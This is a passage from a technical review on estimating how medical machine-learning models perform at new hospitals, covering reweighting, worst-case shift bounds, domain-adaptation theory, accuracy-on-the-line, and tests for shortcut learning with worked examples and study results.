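Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, two hospitals in the same health network with similar patients. In the Hospital A data, the worst 39% of cases had an ordering rate of 23%, so the researchers expected accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than the accuracy on those cases. The measured accuracy at Hospital B was about equal to this lower bound and well within the 95% confidence interval.

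This result is encouraging, but it covers only one target, and the researchers used Hospital B's ordering rate to choose the 39%. Accuracy is also a weak test here, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy from doubling the ordering rate as small, so the ordinary internal score was probably a close estimate too.

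The method gives a floor on performance for the shifts it considers. The model should do better in most target environments within that range, so the estimate isn't meant to match its actual performance closely.

The worst case can be an environment that would never occur. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, simulate a hospital that tests 73% of its sick patients and 27% of its healthy ones. The worst 20% of these patients can consist entirely of healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, which would represent a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

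They instead let the team limit how much the odds of a test may change for sick and healthy patients, so it can rule out absurd combinations. Their method estimates the loss with a quadratic approximation around the internal data. This is less noisy than reweighting when a continuous variable shifts a lot, but the approximation becomes less accurate as shifts grow. The team still has to decide which shifts are realistic, which can't be calculated from the internal data.

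### How reweighting misses a shortcut

In the age example, suppose the model uses only a mark left by the scanner and diagnoses disease whenever the mark is present. At the source, this is right for 90% of young patients and 70% of old ones. At the target, 60% of patients are old, and the mark is present in half of the sick and half of the healthy patients in both age groups, so the model's accuracy is 0.50. Weighting by age still gives 0.78, and the worst 40% by age gives 0.75, because both calculations rely on the mark being as accurate within each age group as it was at the source.

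The internal data could have revealed the problem, because the mark and the diagnosis disagree in 160 of every 1,000 internal cases. If the target hospital publishes how often the mark appears among sick and healthy patients separately, El-Hay and Yanover's method will give those 160 cases half the total weight and correctly estimate the model's performance as 0.50. The overall frequency of the mark would not be enough, because it could be the same at both hospitals. A worst-case analysis could also find the problem if someone had recorded the mark and allowed its relation to the diagnosis to change.

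Now suppose the mark and the diagnosis always agree at the source. The model is right in every internal case, so its accuracy is 1.00 under any weighting and in any subpopulation, but it will be 0.50 at the target. If the target's table gives the mark separately for sick and healthy patients, no weights can reproduce the table, and the program can detect this. If the table leaves out the mark, the program estimates an accuracy of 1.00 and gives no warning.

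The COVID-19 datasets described earlier are close to this case. An analyst can reweight them by age, sex or severity, but every positive image will still come from one source and every negative image from another.

### When reweighting catches one

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) shows how much internal counterexamples can reveal. The study used a neural network to detect hip fractures in X-rays from a hospital that also recorded patient details, such as age and recent falls, and visit details, such as the scanner used and whether the doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority.

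They kept the 207 test images with fractures and chose about 200 without, so that the two groups became increasingly alike. This is a simple form of reweighting in which each image has a weight of 1 or 0.

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All images | 0.78 |
| Random selection of images without fractures | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient details | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital details | 0.52 |

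Once neither patient nor hospital details could predict a fracture, the network did no better than guessing. Matching on age and sex alone would have shown almost none of this drop. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's hip-fracture network, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, but they had fewer details to match on.

The 0.52 is not an estimate of an external score, because some of the cues that matching removed would still work elsewhere. Older people who have recently fallen, for example, are more likely to have a broken hip almost anywhere. To estimate the score at another hospital, the team would have to weight the cases to reproduce that hospital's actual mix.

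The sepsis experiment also exposed a cue of this kind. The correlation between having sepsis and having the test weakened as the worst-case subpopulation shrank. The model was therefore at risk in hospitals that test widely, where a test order is a weaker sign of how ill the patient is. The researchers could see this because the Hospital A data included patients with sepsis who had not had the test and patients without sepsis who had.

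Thams and colleagues tried something similar with a network that classified computer-generated faces as male or female. They allowed limited changes in how attributes such as baldness and lipstick related to sex and age. The worst shifts they found lowered accuracy from 0.912 to 0.874 on average, and they had estimated 0.863 for the shifted accuracy from the source data alone. In a typical shift, more of the older women were bald and fewer of the young women wore lipstick, which suggests the network relied on those cues.

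The method worked on the generated faces because the researchers knew every attribute in them. It can change how often lipstick appears, but it doesn't directly cover a change in how lipstick looks. The researchers warn that a worst-case score can create false confidence if the chosen shifts leave out an important real-world change.

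## Why internal data do not settle the external score by themselves

Every method so far supplements the labelled data from one source with an assumption about which cues will fail, a record of which hospital each case came from, or a figure from the target environment. They all need this extra information because the same internal data are compatible both with targets where a model works well and with targets where it is useless.

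### One model, two possible targets

Suppose again that a model diagnoses disease from a scanner mark alone. This time, half the patients at the source are sick, and the mark agrees with the diagnosis for 95% of the sick and 95% of the healthy. The model's internal accuracy and AUROC are both 0.95.

The model might go to either of two hospitals. At North, the mark has the same link with disease as at the source, so the model's accuracy is 0.95. At South, the mark appears at random, so the model's accuracy is 0.50. The internal images, the labels, the model's weights and every score calculated from them are the same in both cases. A method that uses nothing else must therefore give the same estimate for both hospitals.

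If that estimate is e, its error is |0.95 − e| at North and |e − 0.50| at South. The two errors add up to at least 0.45, so at least one of them is 0.225 or more. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.725, which is off by 0.225 at both hospitals. Neither a million more internal patients nor proof that the model relies on the mark would reduce this worst-case error. If there could also be a hospital where the mark indicates health as reliably as it used to indicate disease, the model would score 0.05 there, and the unavoidable worst-case error would double to 0.45.

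The table shows what some simple estimates give in this example.

| Estimate | Value | Error at North | Error at South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal score | 0.95 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Shuffling estimate, if the mark survives shuffling | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 0.725 | −0.225 | +0.225 |

The internal score is exact if cues keep their link with the label, and the shuffling estimate is exact if the surviving cues lose it. The two estimates differ only because of these assumptions. Holding out sites doesn't settle which assumption is correct, because the mark could be equally reliable at every internal hospital.

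One could instead assign a probability to each case. If four out of five new hospitals resemble North, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. This is a sensible way to forecast, but the "four out of five" has to come from experience with other hospitals.

Internal data can still narrow the question. Suppose a second model also looks at the lungs, and is right in 98% of cases where the mark agrees with the diagnosis and 60% of cases where it doesn't. If those two rates hold elsewhere, and the mark agrees in a share r of the target's cases, the model's accuracy there is

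0.98r + 0.60(1 − r).

This gives 0.96 at North and 0.79 at South, so the midpoint is off by only about 0.09. The less a model relies on the mark, the less its score depends on r. But the internal data contain no information about r at a new hospital, and someone must notice the mark before asking about it.

*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves a result close to this construction. The model with the lowest possible error on one distribution can be nearly perfect there and still fail on another, so the failure doesn't come from too little data or careless training.

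*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports an experiment on handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label. Standard training methods were accurate in environments where the link ran in the usual direction but did poorly in one where it was reversed. Adding another environment with the usual link left the worst score far from the typical one, while adding one with a reversed link brought the two scores much closer.

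### What the theory of domain adaptation adds

Domain adaptation is the study of how to train a model in one environment (the source) for use in another (the target). Success depends on similarities between the two environments' data distributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions about those similarities a learner needs when it has labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

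*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* examines, among other assumptions, the assumption that the unlabelled distributions are close. The scanner mark shows why this isn't enough to determine a score. Suppose the mark appears on half the X-rays at each of the three hospitals (the source, North and South), and the images contain no other information about the disease. Then unlabelled images from all three follow the same distribution, but the model scores 0.95 at two of the hospitals and 0.50 at the other.

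Another condition is that at least one model of the type in use has a low error in both environments. If the disease is visible in the lungs, a model that correctly identifies it there would meet this condition. But the existence of such a model doesn't change the score of the model that relies on the mark.

The theorems concern learning a good model for the target, which is a different task from scoring a fixed one, but a related bound shows which quantities are missing in both. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes, gives a version of it for a model f trained on n source cases. With high probability,

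err_Q(f) ≤ min_h err_P(h) + 2C√(V/n) + E_P|η_P(x) − η_Q(x)| + d(P, Q).

Here err is the error rate, h ranges over all models of the same type, V measures how flexible that type is, and C is a constant. η(x) is the probability that a case with input x is positive, and d is the distance between the two input distributions.

For the scanner mark at South, the lowest source error is 0.05, the labelling probabilities differ by 0.45 for every patient, and the inputs do not differ. With plenty of source data, the bound is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, which equals the model's error rate there. More internal data would shrink only the term containing n. The last two terms describe the target, so nobody can calculate them from the source.

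Assuming that the environments are similar can also help less than one might expect. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target distributions are related, the number of cases a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found that most of those cases could be unlabelled ones from the target, so such data provably help learning.

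Unlabelled data often help with estimating scores too. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, the method described in the first section. It reports that the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, on shifts that included artificially corrupted images, re-collected datasets and new subpopulations. But in the version of the example where unlabelled images from North and South are indistinguishable, the method would have to give the same estimate for both. Its record is evidence that confidence tends to fall with accuracy in the kinds of shift that researchers have tested, and a hospital that uses the method assumes that its own shift is of that kind.

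### When equal internal scores hide different models

In the scanner example, the model is fixed and the target environment is uncertain. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for the opposite problem, in which models with equal internal scores behave differently in the same environment.

Camelyon17-WILDS, a public set of breast-cancer tissue images, shows how much external accuracy can vary among models with the same internal accuracy. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour, and the external test images come from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained a range of networks and simpler models on it with different random seeds. Models with an internal accuracy of 95% had external accuracies from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%.

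Some of that spread remained after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the spread significantly but did not eliminate it. Starting from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, did not make external accuracy any easier to predict from internal accuracy.

These figures happen to match the scanner example, so one prediction for all the 95% models would again be wrong by at least about 0.225 for some of them. No test of the model can distinguish North from South in the scanner example, but with underspecification the models themselves differ, so testing which features each one uses might separate the good ones from the bad.

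### Accuracy on the line

The main empirical reply is that models rarely behave as unpredictably as the theory allows. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models on various tasks. For most pairs of environments, a model's internal accuracy predicted its external accuracy very closely, although Camelyon17 was an exception.

They plotted one point per model, with internal accuracy on one axis and external accuracy on the other. Before drawing a line, they converted each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which gives the number of standard deviations below which that share of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 becomes about 2. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a straight line on the ordinary scale can hold only over part of the range, whereas probit values have no limits. The fitted line is

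Φ⁻¹(external accuracy) = c + k · Φ⁻¹(internal accuracy),

where c and k are the same for all the models on that pair of environments.

The fits were often very tight. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on a new set collected in a similar way, R² was 0.997 (1 means every point lies on the line). It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.881 for networks first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for those trained from scratch. These two groups followed different lines.

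Suppose two other models have already been tested at the target hospital. One had an accuracy of 0.80 internally and 0.65 externally, and the other 0.90 and 0.78. On the probit scale, the line through these points has a slope of 0.88. It predicts that a new model with an internal accuracy of 0.95 will score 0.86 at the target hospital, without anyone having to test the new model there.

However, the other two models had to be tested on external data first. With only the new model's internal score of 0.95, both c and k are unknown, and any external score fits some line. The method replaces external data about the model under test with external data about its predecessors.

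### Why the points fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory that also shows what c and k depend on. Each case is a list of d numbers. The average for positive cases is μ and for negative cases −μ, and each number varies around its average with standard deviation σ. A model with weights θ adds up the weighted numbers and checks whether the total is above zero. Its accuracy is Φ(s), where

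s = θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)

is the distance from the class average to the model's decision boundary, in standard deviations.

In the target, the average for positive cases becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, the average for negative cases is the opposite, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. The model's external accuracy then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(external accuracy) = (α/γ)s + (β/γσ)(θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The last factor measures how closely the random direction lines up with the model's own weights. When the number of dimensions d is large, this factor is usually tiny, around 1/√d, so all the models lie close to a line with slope α/γ.

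The slope depends on the target environment, so researchers cannot determine it from internal data alone. In a simulation with a slope of α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an internal accuracy of 0.95 implies an external accuracy of about 0.88. With a slope of 0.9, the same internal accuracy would imply 0.93.

The theory also requires Δ to be independent of the model, so the shift can't depend on which features the model relies on. This condition can fail when a shortcut stops working, because the feature that changes is the one the model learned to use. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. A hospital that stops using a scanner mark without any adversarial intent has much the same effect on a model that relies on the mark.

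### When better internal models do worse outside

If a shortcut works at the source but misleads in the target, a model that relies on it more should score higher internally and lower externally. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues looked for this pattern, which never appeared in some earlier studies.

They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data. Among models built on the same network, longer training tended to give slightly higher internal accuracy and lower external accuracy. The internal differences were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 models with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. These models showed a clear trend of external accuracy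 falling as internal accuracy rose, alongside another trend of both rising together. The researchers suggest that external accuracy improves up to a point and then declines as the model fits the source data too closely.

The falling trend disappeared when the plot included all ten networks but only the ordinary models trained for ten passes. The points formed a vertical line because these models had nearly equal internal scores but widely varying external ones. Earlier studies could have missed inverse relations by comparing models that were too similar in internal accuracy.

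Teney and colleagues found some inverse relation between internal and external performance in four of five further datasets. They also proved that adding an unreliable feature to a linear model can lower its error on the source data and raise it on the target data.

Our own calculation with one feature shows how. Let y be a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the feature equal y plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 at the source, the best prediction is 0.8 times the feature, which cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in the target, the same rule has an error of 2.6 there, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring the feature and always predicting 0.

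Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common inverse relations are. Their most detailed example is a dataset on which Miller and colleagues had already found no linear relation, so their results don't contradict most of the tight linear fits. They do undermine the general advice to improve a model's internal score and expect its external score to improve too, because nobody can know in advance which pattern a new task will show.

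### Whether the benchmarks could have shown the harm

The tight fits might also reflect the choice of test sets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. When these conditions hold, the line relating internal to external accuracy disappears. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier version of the argument, describes such a condition, in which the shortcut's link with the label reverses or becomes sufficiently weak.

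The researchers then audited leading benchmarks for performance in new environments and found that most still showed the line. They call these benchmarks misspecified. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that models can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on a misspecified benchmark's external test.

It is fair to call a benchmark "misspecified" if it is meant to test for shortcuts, but this criticism may matter less to a hospital that only wants to know its external score. If shortcuts keep working at the target site, the line relating internal to external scores and the model's good score there are both real. The criticism matters when someone treats lines from such benchmarks as evidence that shortcuts will be harmless at a new site, because those benchmarks contain few targets where shortcuts could have done harm.

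Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, went further and looked for harm inside datasets that do show the line. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source and record each one's internal accuracy.
2. Run all of them on the labelled external cases and record which cases each model gets right.
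3. Search for a subset of those cases, of a chosen size, on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with internal accuracy.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The researchers count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal of the line. The table gives the largest subset they report for each dataset, with shares calculated from the published counts.

| External data | Cases | Largest subset with a reversed line | Share |
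|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The X-ray models were trained on four public datasets to tell X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none, and the external cases came from the Boston dataset. The correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.86 over all the external cases but −0.60 over the selected 55,000.

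The selected cases were not simply the hardest ones, because the cases that models most often got wrong gave a correlation close to zero. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The reversal persisted, though more weakly, when the models used in the search and those used in the check came from different network families.

Any search through 71,433 labelled cases for the lowest correlation will find something lower than average, and no hospital will receive exactly those patients, so the size of these subsets doesn't show how often a reversal would occur in practice. A negative correlation also describes the order of the models, not the size of the differences between them, which could be one percentage point or 20. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could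 be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations support only the weaker claim that better models tended to do worse on those cases. The published abstract of Salaudeen and colleagues says only that the positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging over different kinds of cases.

Even so, the X-ray result is a version of the two-hospital example with real images. Choosing the model with the best internal score works well when the target is all the Boston cases but tends to work badly when the target is the selected 77%, even though the models and the internal data are the same.

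### Whether the line can supply the missing assumption

The line can supply the missing assumption when several earlier models have known scores in the target, those scores fit a line closely, and the new model is similar to the earlier ones and comes from the same source data. A hospital that has tested several products on the same task might be in this position. Its estimate of the next product's score in the target would probably be more accurate than the internal score, but it would not rest on internal data alone.

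Without scores from the target, the regularity offers at most a reason to prefer the model with the higher internal score. That preference is reasonable when the target is much like the source. It is least reliable for a team worried about shortcuts, because a shortcut that fails in the target can reverse the order of the models. Using a line fitted at another hospital doesn't help much, because the slope depends on the target. Using a line fitted to another kind of model doesn't help much either, as the results on wildlife photographs showed.

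A small labelled sample from the target can supply the missing information. In the scanner example, ten randomly chosen labelled patients would usually be enough to tell whether the target hospital is like North or South. If a team concludes that the hospital is like North whenever the model is right for at least eight of the ten, the team will be wrong about 1% of the time when the hospital is like North and 5% of the time when it is like South.

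Most real differences are smaller and take more patients to detect, but adding unlabelled cases can make estimates from a small labelled sample more accurate. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 20, 50 or 100 labelled cases with 1,000 unlabelled ones and the outputs of several models. They report errors about a fifth as large as those from the labelled cases alone. Their method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, which a hospital can arrange by choosing at random which of its own patients' cases to label.

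## Whether a predicted drop shows shortcut learning

People use the shuffling estimate to argue both that a model will score lower in untested environments and that it uses a shortcut, but evidence for one claim can be weak evidence for the other.

A drop in performance is easy to confuse with shortcut learning. When the Boston X-ray network's AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.73 at Stanford, Ong Ly and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the network had learned "multiple shortcuts". According to the review *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a model whose performance collapses at a new institution "never learned the underlying biology at all".

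A predicted drop is even weaker evidence of shortcut learning, because the shuffled-data score measures whether a shortcut is available, not whether the model relies on it. Even if the model's performance then falls by the predicted amount, something other than the shortcut may have caused the fall.

### The four combinations

| | Score falls in the target | Score holds in the target |
|---|---|---|
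| Model relies on a shortcut | A COVID-19 network responds to the lettering on X-rays, and the new hospital's lettering is different | A Parkinson's model responds to slow walking, and the new clinic's patients also walk slowly |
| Model relies on the intended signal | The new hospital's patients have milder disease | A heart-attack model meets similar patients a few months later |

Detecting COVID-19 from X-rays is a well-documented case in which a performance drop accompanied shortcut learning. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* uses two datasets. The first was assembled in the common way, with positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and negative ones from the NIH. In the second, both kinds came from hospitals in one region of Spain. A network trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of its predictive performance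 (presumably measured from chance) on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

The drop alone didn't show why the networks failed, so the researchers tested other explanations. Simpler models generalised no better. Differences in labelling could also have caused the drop, because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, while X-rays in journals are more likely to show visible disease. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

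The researchers also altered the suspected cues. X-rays carry small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the positive and negative sources. Swapping the letters between one positive and one negative image multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280 (our conversion from the published log odds). When the researchers instead swapped random patches of the same size, none of the 1,000 patches lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative image's odds more. This is direct evidence that the network relied on the letters, although the figures come from a single pair of images.

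A score can also fall when the model uses only the intended signal. Suppose a network ranks a severe case above a healthy patient 95% of the time and a mild case above a healthy patient 70% of the time. If 80% of the sick patients at the source are severe, its AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. At a clinic where half of the sick patients are severe, its AUROC is 0.825, although the network ranks severe and mild cases as well as before.

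Heart attacks may have become harder to detect on ECGs. In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks of the same type on two sets of ECGs. The AUROC was 0.924 on PTB-XL, a public collection mostly from the 1990s, and 0.793 on Swedish emergency patients from 2017 and 2018. The researchers point out that modern blood tests reveal much smaller heart attacks, so those in the older data are probably easier to identify. Because each score comes from a different network, the gap doesn't measure how much one network's performance would drop on new data. But the scores suggest that a network trained on the old ECGs could do worse on the new ones without having learned a shortcut.

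A change in labelling can have the same effect. If 30% of the people who test positive for COVID-19 have clear lungs, a network that recognises visible disease perfectly will do no better than chance on them. Its AUROC would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

The Swedish ECGs also come close to a case with neither a shortcut nor a drop. Nyström and colleagues set aside all visits after 5 October 2018 as a second test set. One of their best networks scored 0.857 on randomly chosen earlier patients and 0.846 on the later ones. A classifier that saw only details of the ECG machine could not predict heart attacks at all. This was a mild test, because the later patients came to the same eight hospitals within three months.

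The shuffling estimate can't distinguish these combinations. It would miss a drop caused by milder cases at the target, because those cases don't change the internal data. It would also wrongly predict a drop for a shortcut that the target shares. When the Stanford network was tested in Boston, most of the predicted drop did not occur. The Boston hospital might have shared some of Stanford's shortcuts, or the network might hardly have used the ones available to it.

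### Shortcuts that survive an external test

The COVID-19 networks may have kept some of their shortcuts in the external test. The researchers found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in the external dataset as in their own. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that uses sex to predict the disease will keep part of its score. Differences in how patients were positioned also carried over between the datasets. In one test, moving the shoulders to the top corners of an image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

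The researchers concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, because half of it disappeared in the external test and shortcuts explained some of the rest. They did not measure how much shortcuts explained. They showed that sex and beam direction were available as cues in both places, but did not show that the COVID-19 networks used them.

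A stronger example comes from attempts to diagnose brain and nerve diseases from the way people walk. Wang, Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, audited a public dataset of 63 people who were healthy or had Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). They trained one model on 37 measures of stride rhythm and others on facts about the person, such as age and height. They repeated the audit on a second cohort of 110 Parkinson's patients and healthy people from other countries, whose gait had been measured with a different kind of sensor.

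| What the model saw | AUROC, first cohort | AUROC, second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 37 gait measures | 0.832 | 0.828 |
| Age, sex, height, weight and body mass index | 0.812 | 0.465 |
| Age alone | 0.697 | 0.545 |
| Walking speed alone | 0.699 | 0.746 |

In the first cohort, the median age was 35 for the healthy volunteers and 68 for the Parkinson's patients, so a model could do well by separating young from old. The second cohort was better matched, with medians of 63 and 67, and age was almost useless for telling the groups apart. But the Parkinson's patients still walked more slowly. A model using speed alone achieved much of the gait model's score, so speed had replaced age as the shortcut.

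The two scores in the top row come from separately trained models, so neither is an external score, and together they don't show that the second cohort confirmed the first. The external scores were also good. A model trained on the second cohort scored 0.833 on the healthy people and Parkinson's patients of the first, and a model trained on those people scored 0.793 on the second cohort. However, a model that relies on slow walking could score well on both tests.

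A separate model that does well on speed alone shows that speed is available as a shortcut, but not that the original model relies on it. To test reliance more directly, Wang and colleagues removed the part of each gait measure that age and speed could predict, then retrained the model. Performance fell by 0.076 in the first cohort and 0.087 in the second. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because Parkinson's disease itself slows people down and the adjustment may have removed some information about the disease as well. A clinic could measure speed alone unless it needs to tell Parkinson's disease from other causes of slow walking.

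The cohorts are also small. In the first, the gait model's advantage over the five body measures was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to +0.12, so the gait measures may still add useful information. They probably do for Huntington's disease, because the AUROC for that group only fell from 0.812 to 0.804 after the adjustment. The second cohort had no Huntington's patients, so it could not be used to check this.

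New equipment may explain another drop in the same study. The second cohort came from two recording sites, and a classifier could identify a person's site with an AUROC of 0.949. But both sites had similar proportions of patients, so recognising the site did not help with the diagnosis. The gait models' performance still fell from about 0.83 to between 0.75 and 0.76 when Wang and colleagues trained them at one site and tested them at the other. Training on about half as many people could also explain part of this drop.

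*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* tested ten language models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a passage. All ten had learned the task from SQuAD, a standard set of such questions. The study looked for five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and measured how much lower accuracy was on the second group.

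They then ranked the models by reliance and by their scores on each of five outside datasets. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset | τ between its ranking and the reliance ranking | Accuracy lost without shortcuts by a model trained on it |
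|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (internal) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

The TriviaQA ranking agreed with the reliance ranking on about 41 of the 45 pairs of models. The NaturalQuestions ranking agreed on about 25, hardly better than chance. NaturalQuestions and SearchQA were both worse predictors of reliance than SQuAD's internal test.

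With only ten models, a τ of up to about 0.5 can easily arise by chance, so the gaps among the top four datasets mean little. The paper gives 0.81 for TriviaQA in one place and 0.87 in another. The high values may also partly reflect general ability, if better models both score higher everywhere and depend less on shortcuts. The practical differences were also small. NewsQA and NaturalQuestions both ranked the same model first, and it lost 4.7% of its accuracy on average when a shortcut stopped working, compared with 3.6% for the model that relied least on shortcuts.

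The last column of the table helps explain why outside tests can miss shortcuts. The researchers trained a model on each dataset and used SQuAD's questions to measure how much it relied on shortcuts. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy as the one trained on SQuAD, so the same shortcuts must often work in those datasets too. Yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for exposing shortcuts in other models, so a model's reliance on shortcuts did not predict how useful its training dataset would be as a test.

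### Judging a shortcut detector by external scores

An external test score is an imperfect measure of how well a shortcut detector works if a model that relies on a shortcut can pass the test and one that doesn't can fail it.

Suppose 50 of 100 models rely on a shortcut. In the target environment, the shortcut fails for 30 of them, which lose accuracy, and still works for the other 20. Of the 50 models that don't rely on a shortcut, 10 lose accuracy because the target's cases are harder. A perfect shortcut detector would flag the 50 models that rely on one. But if it were judged by whether accuracy fell, it would have 20 false alarms and 10 misses, and score only 70%. A method that predicted every drop perfectly would score 100% on this test and be wrong about shortcuts in 30 models.

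The 11 dataset pairs in the original shuffling study can therefore show how well the estimate forecasts external scores, but not how well it detects shortcuts. Testing detection requires cases where researchers already know whether the model relies on a shortcut, usually because they planted one.

### Testing reliance with internal data

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, vary how much information about a patient's age a network carries, and watch what happens to its predictions. The test has four steps:

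1. Add a second output to the network, so that it predicts age as well as disease.
2. Train many versions of the network. In some, reward good age predictions, which makes the shared layers carry more information about age. In others, penalise them, which removes some of it.
3. Freeze each version and measure how accurately a simple model can predict age from its internal layers.
4. Check whether the versions with more age information also have error rates that vary more with age.

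If they do, the networks are probably using age as a shortcut. If they don't, the information may be present but idle.

The researchers trained 125 versions of a network that detects fluid around the lungs. The rank correlation between a version's error in predicting age and the unevenness of its performance was −0.22, which is negative because a larger error means less age information. When they removed some patients from the training data so that those with fluid were on average 11 years older than those without, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant. Because the researchers had strengthened the link between age and fluid themselves, this is good evidence that the test responds to shortcuts.

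The amount of age information in a network, by itself, poorly predicted how much its performance changed with age. Among networks with similar amounts (age errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years), performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data.

A skin-disease model gave a less certain result. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the model encoded a lot of age information, and its performance varied widely across ages. But the correlation was −0.18, which was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause, but this is uncertain because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays.

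The test requires every patient's age and many rounds of training, and its result applies more to a training method than to any single trained network. It measures how unevenly a network performs across patients rather than how well it performs on external data, so it could miss a shortcut that lowers performance equally for all ages at a new hospital.

A much easier test is to predict the label from acquisition metadata alone. Nyström and colleagues gave a classifier the ECG machine's brand, software version, location and cart number, without the ECG itself. Its AUROC for predicting heart attacks was 0.495, which is close to chance. The test is most informative when the score is this low, because a network gains little from recognising the machine if the machine doesn't help predict the diagnosis. A high score would show only that a shortcut was available, as with the file properties of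 the children's X-rays described earlier. The test also can't cover unrecorded factors, such as where a nurse placed the electrodes.

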